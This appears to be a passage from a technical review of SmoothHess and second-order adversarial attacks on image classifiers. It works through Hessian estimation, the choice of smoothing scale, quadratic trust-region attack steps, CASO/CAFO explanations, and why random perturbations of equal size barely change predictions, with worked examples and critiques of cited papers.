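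Torop and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of samples n sufficient for the estimated curvature to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value in every direction at once, with a chosen probability. This number grows in proportion to the number of pixels d and to the inverse square of the tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many samples, while raising the probability adds comparatively few. The dependence on d is plausible because each sample contributes a matrix of rank at most 2. The bound contains constants that depend on the network and the noise, so it doesn't give a specific value for n. It is stated for piecewise linear functions, but the proof uses that property only to show that the gradient is bounded, which is also true of the gradient of a softmax probability.

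The matrix itself is the larger burden. Each sample requires on the order of d² multiplications on top of its backward pass, and the matrix has d² entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes up about 38 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image and 90 gigabytes for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Computing SmoothGrad alongside SmoothHess adds almost no work, since the gradients are already available.

Many uses of a Hessian need only its product with a few vectors. For a smooth function with gradient g, and a fixed vector v,

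Hv = ∇(g·v).

This takes two backward passes and about as much memory as a gradient, as *Hessian Surgery* (2026) explains for a network's 23 million weights. The same identity holds for pixels. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) applied it to CIFAR images to look for hidden triggers planted in training data. It used the products in the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the directions of greatest curvature by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, so it never needed the full 3,072 × 3,072 matrix.

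Granziol differentiated the cross-entropy loss, whose Hessian isn't zero. Applied to a logit of a ReLU network, the same code would return zeros. With SoftPlus in place of ReLU it works directly. For Gaussian smoothing, one can multiply the estimator by v before adding anything up:

Ĥv = (1/(2nσ²)) Σᵢ [δᵢ(gᵢ·v) + gᵢ(δᵢ·v)]

Every term is a vector of length d. Storing 1,000 noise vectors and their gradients for a 224 × 224 photograph takes about 75 times less memory than the full matrix. Torop and colleagues suggest a related method, estimating only the leading eigenvectors, but leave it to future work.

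Mehrotra and colleagues instead save computation by choosing one important "seed" pixel in a region and computing only its interactions with the other pixels, which form one row of the Hessian. Pixels that interact strongly with the seed join its group and can become new seeds. For one network on bird photographs, the average runtime was 15.8 seconds for one group and 25.0 seconds for five. They use the Hessian only to find the groups. They score the groups with gradients, because second derivatives vanish where the output has saturated.

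### How far the smoothing reaches

To choose σ, it helps to know how far the noisy copies lie from the image. The squared length of δ is a sum of d squared draws, each averaging σ², so the length is typically close to σ√d, and with many pixels it varies little relative to its size. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, and most noise vectors have lengths within about 1.3% of 55.4σ. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the image.

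To collect information from distance r, one sets

σ = r/√d.

For r = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, σ = r/√d gives 0.0045. The text of Torop and colleagues' paper prints the covariance matrix as (r/√d)I, but it should be (r²/d)I because the diagonal entries are variances. The printed version would give σ = 0.067 and put the noisy copies at a distance of 3.7 instead of 0.25. The experiments use the correct relation. For the measurements of how well a surrogate fits the network on average, the tabulated values of σ² match a shell at three quarters of the radius under study.

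Noise levels that produce attractive saliency maps move an image much further than most attacks do. Noise at 10% of the pixel range puts the noisy copies at a distance of 2.8 from the original on MNIST, 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on a 224 × 224 photograph. The largest attacks by Torop and colleagues were 1.75 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. A SmoothGrad map with the usual settings therefore describes the classifier's average behaviour well outside the region these attacks reach.

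Matching the shell to the attack size isn't obviously right either. Noise of total length r is spread over all d dimensions, so it moves the image by only about r/√d along any one direction, which is 0.018 on CIFAR-10 with r = 1. The smoothed gradient then averages over many images at distance 1, but practically none of them lie far along the direction of the attack. Torop and colleagues made a similar point, that attacks depend on a network's extreme behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and chose σ for their attacks by testing values on separate images.

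### Two tests with known interactions

Nobody knows the true pixel interactions in a photograph classifier, so Torop and colleagues trained ReLU networks on two artificial datasets with two inputs, where they had set the interactions themselves. For both, they measured the Hessian at the origin with SmoothHess and with SoftPlus, over a wide range of smoothing levels.

In the first dataset, Four Quadrant, the points form a fine grid on the square from −2 to 2. The label is Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the first to fourth quadrants. A six-layer network learned the labels almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ equals K inside each quadrant, and all four quadrants meet at the origin. A surrogate that weights the quadrants equally should therefore return their average there, (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5, at every level of smoothing.

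SmoothHess matched the correct value of 2.5 for σ² between about 0.003 and 1. Below that range, it picked up small irregularities in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian missed 2.5 at nearly every β from 0.1 to 10,000, matching it only in a narrow range somewhere between 100 and about 3,200. A user who didn't already know the answer could not have known which β to pick.

The test clearly shows that SoftPlus weights the surroundings unevenly. It is weaker evidence for SmoothHess, because the target of 2.5 assumes equal weighting, which Gaussian noise provides by construction. A nonzero entry in the SmoothHess matrix also doesn't mean that the labelling rule contains that interaction. Applying the SmoothHess formula to the labels themselves gives about 3.8 for the interaction of each input with itself, although no quadrant's formula contains a squared term. The smoothed function does have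 this curvature, because it averages over the kinks along the axes.

Nested Interactions, the second dataset, tests whether changing σ reveals what happens at different distances. The label depends on how far a point is from the origin:

| Distance from the origin | Label | x₁ with itself | x₁ with x₂ | x₂ with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | ½x₁² + x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
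| Above 1.2 | −5x₁x₂ | 0 | −5 | 0 |

With very little noise (σ² below 0.0001), SmoothHess again gave only local irregularities or values near zero. Above that level, both interactions involving x₁ were close to 1. The interaction of x₁ with itself began to fall towards 0 at around σ² = 0.03, and the one between x₁ and x₂ towards −5 at around σ² = 0.1. Both the order of these changes and the values they moved towards were correct. Smoothing the labelling rule itself, extended beyond the training square, gives an x₁–x₂ interaction of 0.85 at σ² = 0.1 and −4.8 at σ² = 1, which fits this pattern. As σ² approached 1, many noisy points fell outside the square, where the network had seen no data. As β decreased, the interactions from the SoftPlus Hessian did not follow a comparable sequence in either order or size.

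This is better evidence for SmoothHess than Four Quadrant is, because the data fixes the distances at which the interactions change. However, the rings are centred on the point under study, which suits a surrogate that weights points by distance. Torop and colleagues also caution that the labels jump at the two circles, so no ReLU network can reproduce them exactly, and the trained network may contain interactions that the data doesn't. In two dimensions, Gaussian noise fills the disc around the origin instead of forming a thin shell, so neither test checks the rule σ = r/√d for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

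## Choosing a perturbation with both gradient and Hessian

With the gradient alone, the best step of a given size points directly opposite the gradient. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes along a step, so using both may give a best step in a different direction. The attacker finds this step by minimising a quadratic function over a ball. This problem is usually not convex, but a computer can still solve it exactly.

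### The quadratic problem

Let G and H be the gradient and Hessian of the output to lower, taken from the classifier or from a smooth surrogate. In this section δ is the perturbation, not noise. To second order, the perturbation changes the output by

q(δ) = Gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

and the attacker wants the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that makes q as low as possible.

Each eigenvector of H is a direction in the space of images, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. If an eigenvalue is negative, the output curves downwards along its eigenvector, and a long enough step either way along it lowers the output. The problem is then not convex, and a method that only moves downhill may stop at a step that isn't the best.

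A simple test still identifies the best step. An allowed step δ is optimal exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 meets three conditions:

- (H + λI)δ = −G.
- H + λI is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues.
- Either λ = 0 or δ has the full length ε.

These conditions are enough to show that δ minimizes q over the allowed steps. The second condition makes the sum of q and the penalty ½λ‖δ‖² convex, and the first then ensures that δ minimizes this sum, so no other allowed step has a lower sum. Any other allowed step also has a penalty no larger than δ's, because either δ already has the full allowed length or λ is zero. Its q therefore cannot be lower.

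The number λ works like a price on length. When it is large, H hardly matters and δ is close to −G/λ, the plain gradient step. As λ falls, the step grows longer and turns towards the directions of lowest curvature. If gᵢ is the gradient's component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue μᵢ, the step's component there is

δᵢ = −gᵢ / (μᵢ + λ).

The step's length shrinks steadily as λ rises, so the attacker only has to search for one number, the λ that gives length ε.

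The search fails in what optimisers call the hard case, when the gradient has no component along the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue μ₁. The second condition keeps λ from going below −μ₁, and at that value the step may still be too short. Setting λ = −μ₁ and adding enough of that eigenvector to reach length ε solves this. Adding or subtracting the eigenvector gives the same q, so there are two best steps.

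### An example with two pixels

Take G = (1, 0) and H = diag(0, −4), so that q(δ) = δ₁ − 2δ₂². The gradient attack lowers the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. The conditions become λδ₁ = −1, (λ − 4)δ₂ = 0 and λ ≥ 4.

If λ is above 4, δ₂ must be zero and the step is (−1/λ, 0), which is shorter than 0.25. So the plain gradient step is best for every ε up to 0.25. For larger ε, λ stays at 4, the first pixel's change stays at −0.25, and all the extra length goes into the second pixel.

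| ε | Output change, gradient step | Best step | Output change, best step | Angle between the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | (−0.10, 0) | −0.10 | 0° |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | (−0.25, 0) | −0.25 | 0° |
| 0.30 | −0.30 | (−0.25, ±0.166) | −0.305 | 34° |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | (−0.25, ±0.433) | −0.625 | 60° |
| 1.00 | −1.00 | (−0.25, ±0.968) | −2.125 | 76° |

Curvature matters only for large enough perturbations, because its effect grows with ε² while the gradient's grows with ε. The two effects become comparable when ε is around ‖G‖/|μ₁|, which is 1/4 here. A gradient attack and a second-order attack can therefore do equally well at small ε even if the Hessian is correct. Even at ε = 0.3, where the best step is 34° away from the gradient, it improves on the gradient step by less than 2%.

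The perturbation's size also has an upper limit, because q is only an approximation. If the output in the example were a probability, it could not fall by 2.125. A Hessian can improve an attack only when the perturbation is large enough for curvature to matter and small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate.

The example is a hard case, in which small errors in the gradient can change the perturbation drastically. With G = (1, 0.01), the best step at ε = 1 is close to (−0.25, −0.968), and with G = (1, −0.01) it is close to (−0.25, +0.968). Choosing the wrong sign for the second component worsens q by only about 0.02. Two estimates of the same gradient can therefore give attacks that are almost equally strong but point in nearly opposite directions.

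### How the SmoothHess attack solves it

Torop and colleagues used the SmoothGrad and SmoothHess estimates for the predicted class's softmax probability as G and H. This Hessian can have eigenvalues of both signs, so they needed a method for non-convex problems. They converted the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which one of the unknowns is a matrix. Since δᵀHδ is the trace of Hδδᵀ, one can replace δδᵀ by a symmetric matrix X and δ by a vector γ:

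minimise ½ tr(HX) + Gᵀγ, subject to tr(X) ≤ ε² and X − γγᵀ positive semidefinite.

The original problem requires X to equal γγᵀ, which is not a convex condition. Loosening this condition leaves the minimum unchanged because the objective is quadratic, the only constraint is a limit on length, and some step is always strictly shorter than ε. In other problems, loosening a condition usually lets the minimum fall below anything a real step can achieve.

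In the hard case, recovering the best step can require X as well as γ. In the example at ε = 1, the program also reaches −2.125 with γ = (−0.25, 0) and X = diag(0.0625, 0.9375), a mixture of the two best steps. This γ has a length of only 0.25, and using it as the perturbation lowers the output by only 0.25.

The matrix X is as large as the Hessian, so Torop and colleagues shrank the problem first:

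1. Compute the eigenvectors of H and sort them by the absolute value of their eigenvalues.
2. Keep the first k, where k is the smallest number whose absolute eigenvalues add up to at least a share T of the total. They set T to 0.98 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and to 0.8 for CIFAR-10.
3. Find the best step of length at most ε that combines only these k eigenvectors.
4. Convert the result back into pixel changes.

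In the coordinates of step 3, H is diagonal, so the search for λ would also solve the problem, without a semidefinite program.

Ignoring the small eigenvalues changes q by at most ½|μ|ε², where μ is the largest eigenvalue left out. Confining the step to the span of the kept eigenvectors can do more harm, because it discards the part of the gradient outside that span. The threshold T doesn't prevent this, since it measures only how much curvature the span contains.

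The two-pixel example is an extreme case because the entire gradient lies outside the span. The Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the second pixel, so k is 1 for any T. The confined step is (0, ±ε), which lowers the output by 2ε². At ε = 1 the decrease is 2, slightly less than the 2.125 from the best unconfined step. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.02, a fifth of what the plain gradient step achieves. This second-order attack is weaker than the gradient attack for every ε below 0.5.

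Adding the part of the gradient outside the span as one more direction would prevent the loss. The simplified H is zero outside the span, so the first optimality condition there becomes λδ = −G, and the best step runs directly against the gradient. Torop and colleagues call the reduced problem "approximately equivalent" and don't discuss the discarded gradient. With T = 0.98, the span is probably large and the loss small, but the CIFAR-10 attacks use T = 0.8 and risk a larger loss. If anything, the shortcut makes SmoothHess look weaker than it is, especially at small ε.

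The solution can also be shorter than ε. With G = (1, 0) and H = diag(2, 0), the output is lowest at δ₁ = −0.5, and going further raises it. A shorter solution is possible only if none of the kept eigenvalues is negative. A random control has the full length ε, so a fair comparison requires checking that the second-order steps do too.

### CASO and CAFO

The same quadratic problem can produce an explanation instead of an attack. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, looked for the change Δ to an image that raises the cross-entropy loss most, and used the absolute values of its entries as importance scores. They put a penalty on the size of Δ instead of a limit. Their second-order method, CASO (context-aware second-order), maximises

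gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖₂²,

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the loss. CAFO, the first-order version, leaves out the Hessian term.

The λ₁ penalty sets many entries of Δ to exactly zero, and Singla and colleagues intended it to pick out groups of pixels that matter together. It can't do this in CAFO, because the objective is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel. Up to a constant factor, the solution is the gradient with each entry moved towards zero by λ₁, and entries smaller than λ₁ in magnitude set to zero. No pixel's score depends on any other pixel's derivative, and interactions between pixels enter only through the Hessian term in CASO.

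With λ₁ = 0, CAFO gives the direction of the gradient and CASO gives

Δ = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g.

This is the first optimality condition for an attack that raises the loss, with 2λ₂ in place of λ. If 2λ₂ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of H, the CASO explanation raises the quadratic approximation of the loss more than any other step of the same length or shorter.

For a ReLU network, the Hessian of this loss is always positive semidefinite. Singla and colleagues derived the formula for it that Wang and colleagues used a year later. Along any direction v, it gives a curvature of

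vᵀHv = Σₖ pₖ(wₖ·v)² − (Σₖ pₖ wₖ·v)²,

where wₖ is the gradient of logit k. The right-hand side is the variance of the logits' slopes along v, weighted by the class probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. Inside one linear piece of the network, the loss therefore never rises by less than its gradient predicts. Maximising such a function is still not a convex problem. Singla and colleagues made it one by setting λ₂ above half the largest eigenvalue, so that the penalty outweighs the curvature in every direction.

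They found that the Hessian often makes little difference. With two classes, it can't change the direction at all, since both g and the only curved direction are parallel to the gradient of the margin. For many classes, they proved that the Hessian barely changes the direction when the predicted class has a probability close to 1, because it then has one dominant eigenvector, nearly parallel to the gradient. Their proof assumes that the other classes share the remaining probability equally, which real predictions rarely do, so the experiment matters more. They computed both explanations, with λ₁ = 0, for 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network. The two nearly coincided for confident predictions and could differ a lot for unconfident ones. A network with some sigmoid units, which isn't piecewise linear, showed a similar trend.

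Part of this agreement may come from the penalty. Singla and colleagues set λ₂ = L/2 + 10, where L is the largest eigenvalue. CASO then divides the gradient's component along the top eigenvector by 20 and its components in flat directions by L + 20. If L is 1, the divisors differ by only 5%, whichever way the eigenvector points. L shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes more confident, so the two explanations would converge even if the top eigenvector and the gradient weren't parallel. This doesn't carry over to an attack of fixed size, because the gradient of the loss shrinks along with L, so the size at which curvature starts to matter need not grow.

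The result also concerns only the curvature that the softmax adds. Singla and colleagues proposed a smoothed CASO that averages g and H over 50 noisy copies of the image. Torop and colleagues say that, without its penalties, smoothed CASO is equivalent to attacking the loss with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess. That isn't quite right for ReLU networks, because averaging ordinary Hessians misses the jumps in the gradient that SmoothHess captures.

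### Other second-order attacks

Several attacks from 2018 to 2022 also used curvature, mostly to beat PGD or to train more robust networks. They differ in how they obtain the curvature and how much they rely on it.

The attack in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) takes several steps and adjusts the size of each. After a step, it compares the actual change in the margin with the change the approximation predicted. If the ratio is above 0.9, the next step may be longer, and if it is below 0.5, the next step must be shorter. The same ratio would be a useful check on an attribution because it directly measures how far from the image the derivatives can be trusted.

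For ReLU networks, Yao and colleagues dropped the Hessian because the margin is piecewise linear. They tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, using a fixed step size. On the AlexNet-based network, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 12.45% after three steps with gradients alone and to 10.73% with the Hessian. After ten steps, both attacks had brought it below 0.5%. The first step is the most relevant to attributions because only it uses derivatives taken at the original image. After that step, accuracy on this network was 51.51% with gradients alone and 50.96% with the Hessian, but on a fully connected network it was slightly higher with the Hessian (47.84%) than without it (47.63%). The Hessian's gains are small given the extra computation needed to solve the quadratic problem at every step.

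Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, avoided computing a Hessian. They needed only its product with the current perturbation v, which they estimated from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

Their attack starts with the perturbation v set to the normalised gradient step. Each round computes the slope of the quadratic approximation at v, g + Hv, and moves v part of the way towards the step of length ε in that direction. Three rounds take four forward and backward passes, compared with ten for a ten-step PGD attack.

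The choice of h matters because a tiny h keeps both gradients inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, so the estimate misses the kinks. A large h captures them, much as smoothing does. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used values of h close to 1 in training. At h = 1, g + Hv is the gradient at the perturbed image x + v, so the second-order method becomes an ordinary iterative attack that recomputes the gradient at each step.

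On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this attack did slightly better than PGD against most networks trained to have smooth losses. Against ordinary networks it did much worse. This fits the theory, since a quadratic approximation works best where the loss is smooth. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also proved that the loss under their attack and the highest possible loss differ by at most

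2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M is the largest third derivative nearby. If the attacker solves the quadratic problem exactly, the first two terms are unnecessary. No allowed step has a higher quadratic value than the chosen one, so only the errors of the approximation can make another step better, and these add up to at most ε³M/3. The bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) considers images where the gradient is almost zero, which can happen after adversarial training. When G = 0, the step that most increases the quadratic approximation of the loss follows the Hessian's top eigenvector. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H, which stretches it most along the direction of greatest curvature. Li and colleagues did one iteration with a random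 vector d, using the gradient at x + d in place of Hd. They averaged this gradient over many draws of d and used the average as the direction for PGD.

Averaging the gradients cancels the Hessian information that the method is meant to use. For example, if the loss is quadratic and its gradient at x is zero, the gradients at x + d and x − d are opposite and average to zero. In expectation, the averaged direction is SmoothGrad applied to the loss, which is a first-order method on a smoothed classifier.

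The new attack was very effective on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. With an L2 limit of 4.0, PGD left accuracy at 92.8%, while the new attack reduced it to 0.0%. The network had looked robust only because PGD failed. The limit was more than twice the largest size that Torop and colleagues used on MNIST, but even with a limit of 2.0 the new attack cut accuracy to 41%. Li and colleagues saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. Their result is better evidence for smoothing the gradient than for using the Hessian.

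Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, moved the image along H⁻¹g, which they approximated with a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, again without storing H. This direction comes from setting the derivative of the quadratic approximation to zero, but it isn't the best one for raising the loss, because it favours directions of low curvature while the optimal step favours those of high curvature. Suppose the loss has gradient (1, 1) and Hessian diag(4, 1). A step of length 1 raises the quadratic approximation by 1.80 along H⁻¹g, 2.66 along the gradient and 3.12 along the optimal direction.

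Qian and colleagues nevertheless report strong results. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, at 8/255 in L∞, accuracy was 42.9% under PGD, 40.6% under AutoAttack and 38.2% under their attack. On MNIST the figures were 55.9%, 49.1% and 30.9%, but the MNIST networks were unusually weak. Li and colleagues trained one that kept 92.5% accuracy under PGD with perturbations almost ten times as large, at 0.3. Qian and colleagues also stress that their attack needs fewer than four iterations while PGD needs 7 to 20, but at the settings they recommend for CIFAR-10, each iteration of their attack takes at least 65 gradient computations.

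All of these attacks solve an approximate problem, so even an exact solution may not be the best attack on the network itself. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) avoids the approximation for some small networks with smooth activations. It computes a lower bound m on the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian that holds at every input. Adding the penalty ½λ‖δ‖² to the margin itself, with λ at least −m, makes the sum convex. If the minimizer of this sum has length exactly ε, it is provably the strongest attack of that size. A related calculation for finding the nearest point on the decision boundary succeeded for 44% of images on a two-layer MNIST network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four.

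## What a random perturbation of the same size does

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a random perturbation of the same size barely changes the output, even when the classifier is easy to attack.

### Drawing the perturbation

A random perturbation of size ε takes three steps:

1. Draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the resulting vector z.
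2. Divide z by its length ‖z‖₂ to get a random unit vector u.
3. Multiply u by ε and add the result to the image.

The numbers in step 1 should come from a normal distribution. The joint density of d independent normal numbers is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂²/2), which depends only on the length of z, so every direction is equally likely. Most other distributions favour some directions. For example, two numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 give points that fill a square, and directions towards the corners are twice as likely as directions along the axes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses normal draws to sample directions around CIFAR-10 images and credits the method to a 1959 note by Mervin Muller.

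Many studies skip the second step and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The length of this noise is close to σ√d, so setting σ = ε/√d gives nearly the same control. Drawing a point uniformly from the ball of radius ε also makes little difference, because in 3,072 dimensions only about 5% of the ball's volume lies closer to the centre than 0.999ε. Results for one kind of noise therefore carry over to the others.

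The random perturbation is the same size as the attack, so size can't explain a difference in their effects, but other properties might. For example, neighbouring pixels may change together in a gradient but not in independent noise, and controlling for that requires structured noise.

### Why a random step barely moves the output

To first order, a step δ = εu changes the output by ε‖g‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and the gradient g. The gradient attack sets cos θ to −1. For a random u, no direction is special, so cos θ has the same distribution as the first coordinate u₁. The mean of u₁ is zero because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so

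E[u₁²] = 1/d.

The typical size of cos θ (its root mean square) is therefore 1/√d. A random step's length is spread across d perpendicular directions, and only one of them is the gradient's.

| Image | d | Typical first-order effect, as a share of the gradient attack's | Typical departure from a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 1/28 | 2.0° |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 1/55 | 1.0° |
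| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 1/388 | 0.15° |

Half of these small effects also raise the output that the attacker wants to lower. With many pixels, u₁ is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so on CIFAR-10 fewer than one random step in 50 million lowers the output by even a tenth as much as the gradient attack does, to first order.

### The average effect of curvature

The second-order change is ½δᵀHδ. Written in terms of the eigenvalues μᵢ of H and the components uᵢ of u along its eigenvectors, it is ½ε² Σᵢ μᵢuᵢ². Each uᵢ² has mean 1/d, so the mean second-order change is

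ε² tr(H) / (2d),

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. A random step therefore meets the average curvature, while an attacker can pick the direction with the lowest. The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries of H, so interactions between different pixels cancel out of the mean. For the output 5x₁x₂ at the origin, the trace is zero, and random steps leave the output unchanged on average.

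The two-pixel example of a second-order attack, with gradient (1, 0) and Hessian diag(0, −4), shows how much the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the image gains extra pixels that have no effect on the output. The new entries of the gradient and the Hessian are all zero, so both attacks stay exactly as strong as before. At ε = 1, the changes in the output are as follows:

| d | Gradient step | Best step | Random step, typical first-order change | Random step, mean second-order change |
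|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2.125 | ±0.71 | −1 |
| 784 | −1 | −2.125 | ±0.036 | −0.0026 |
| 3,072 | −1 | −2.125 | ±0.018 | −0.00065 |
| 150,528 | −1 | −2.125 | ±0.0026 | −0.000013 |

With 3,072 dimensions, the gradient step moves the output 55 times as far as a typical random step, and the best step moves it nearly 120 times as far. The output still depends on only two pixels, in the same way as before, so the gap between attack and control can grow just because the images are larger. A wider gap on ImageNet than on MNIST would therefore not show that gradients are better attributions on ImageNet.

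Random steps would lower the output more if it curved downwards in most directions. If all 3,072 eigenvalues were −4, the mean second-order change would be −2, almost as large as the effect of the best step in the example. Trained networks don't seem to curve this way. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of decision boundaries near 50 correctly classified images. The curvature was notably smaller in subspaces built from random directions than in those built from adversarial ones. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, which partly cancel in a trace. These are measurements of the boundary rather than the Hessian of a probability, so they are only indirect evidence about the trace in the formula.

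### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

A tiny change in the output can still change the prediction if the image is already close to a decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. A random step crosses it only if the step's component towards the boundary, εu₁, is larger than r. Since √d·u₁ is approximately a standard normal number, the chance is

P(cross) ≈ Φ(−r√d/ε),

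where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. (When ε is smaller than r, the true chance is exactly zero, and the formula gives a negligible number for images of this size.)

For a CIFAR-10 image at distance r = 0.05 from the boundary and a random step of size ε = 1, r√d/ε is 0.05 × 55.4 = 2.77. Φ(−2.77) is 0.0028, so about one random step in 360 changes the class. A step straight toward the boundary would reach it at a twentieth of that size. The chance that a random step changes the class rises to 13% at a distance of 0.02 and falls below one in 50 million at 0.1. The control therefore rarely changes the prediction unless the image lies almost on a boundary.

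With only one flat boundary, the chance also never exceeds one half, however large the step, because half of all random steps point away from the boundary.

The formula fits the random control in Torop and colleagues' experiment fairly well. At ε = 0.1, their strongest attack changed 37.5% of CIFAR-10 predictions, so at least that share of the images lay within 0.1 of a boundary. If those images' distances to the boundary were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, random steps of size 1.0 should change about 2.7% of all predictions. They changed 3.5%. Steps of size 0.4 should change about 1.1%, and they changed 1.5%. Both estimates are probably a little low, since the attack probably missed some boundaries within 0.1.

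With several rival classes, adding the chances of crossing each boundary gives too high a total, because a single step may cross two boundaries. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived the exact chance that a linear classifier's prediction survives Gaussian noise. Let rⱼ be the distance to the boundary with class j. The prediction survives if, for every j, the noise moves the image less than rⱼ towards that boundary. These movements are jointly normal, and their correlations are the cosines of the angles between the directions to the boundaries. The chance of survival is therefore a multivariate normal probability, which a computer can estimate quickly. With one rival class it reduces to 1 − Φ(−r/σ), which is the formula above with σ = ε/√d.

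For deep networks, Han and colleagues replaced each rⱼ with the margin divided by the length of its gradient. They computed the margin and gradient at the image itself in one version and averaged them over noisy copies in another. On a CIFAR-10 network, both versions were less accurate for large noise than for small noise, where they were accurate, and the averaged version was somewhat better. Their analysis of quadratic boundaries explains these results. The error bound for the plain version grows with the largest eigenvalue, while the bound for the averaged version depends on how far the largest eigenvalue exceeds the mean one. In high dimensions, the mean eigenvalue shifts the margin by nearly the same amount for every noise draw, and averaging over noisy copies measures that shift.

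Such formulas also require much less computation. Han and colleagues found that counting changed predictions required around 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable answer, while the averaged formula required about five. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, this cut the time on a graphics processor from 20 minutes to 6 seconds.

### How much noise deep networks tolerate

Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so the formula needs testing on deep networks. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, asked how large noise must be to change a prediction with probability q. Let s be that size, measured as the typical length of the noise. For a linear classifier with two classes, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel, and q below 1/3, they proved that

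√d / √(2 ln(1/q)) ≤ s/r ≤ √d / √(1 − √(3q)).

For q = 1%, the crossing formula gives 0.43√d, which is between the bounds of 0.33√d and 1.10√d. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise must therefore be about 167 times as long as the distance to the boundary to change the prediction once in a hundred draws.

Franceschi and colleagues proved similar bounds for noise drawn uniformly from an Lp ball. For L2, the ratio again grows as √d. For L∞, where the noise in each pixel is uniform between −s and s, it grows as ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the classifier's weight vector. This quantity is √d if all pixels have equally large weights, but only 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel, in which case random noise hardly needs to be larger than an attack. An L∞ control is therefore weaker when the classifier relies on more pixels, whereas an L2 control with no preferred direction is equally weak for every w.

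To extend the bounds to deep networks, Franceschi and colleagues assumed that the boundary near an image is approximately flat, meaning that it lies between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image, for some small γ. The bounds then widen by the same factors. This is a strong assumption because it has to hold as far out as the noise reaches, which may be hundreds of times r, though it only needs to hold for most noise draws. Two-dimensional slices through the boundary of an ImageNet network, taken along random directions, did look almost flat.

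They tested the theory on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, using DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary. For 200 images, they searched for the smallest noise that changed the prediction in 1.5% of draws. An estimate based on the boundary distance came close to the measured values for every norm they tried, even though its one constant had been fitted beforehand on a linear MNIST classifier. DeepFool gives only an upper estimate of the distance, so an error there could hide an error in the theory.

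Two further experiments used noise closer to what happens to real images. Reducing the number of colour levels acts roughly like adding uniform noise, and Franceschi and colleagues could reduce most of their ImageNet images to about 3 bits without changing the prediction. In 30,000 images, they also added Gaussian noise to only the nearly white pixels and looked for the noise size that changed the prediction in 15% of draws. In theory, this size should be between ½√d and 2√d times the boundary distance if the gradient has no special relation to the white pixels. Most images roughly fitted this range, but some with many white pixels needed more noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions aren't random with respect to what the classifier uses.

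### From errors under noise back to the boundary

One can also use the crossing formula in reverse. If a network misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary would have to lie at distance

r = −σΦ⁻¹(q).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% under noise, the boundary is 0.23 from the image. Typical noise has a length of 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-10, a 1% error rate therefore implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

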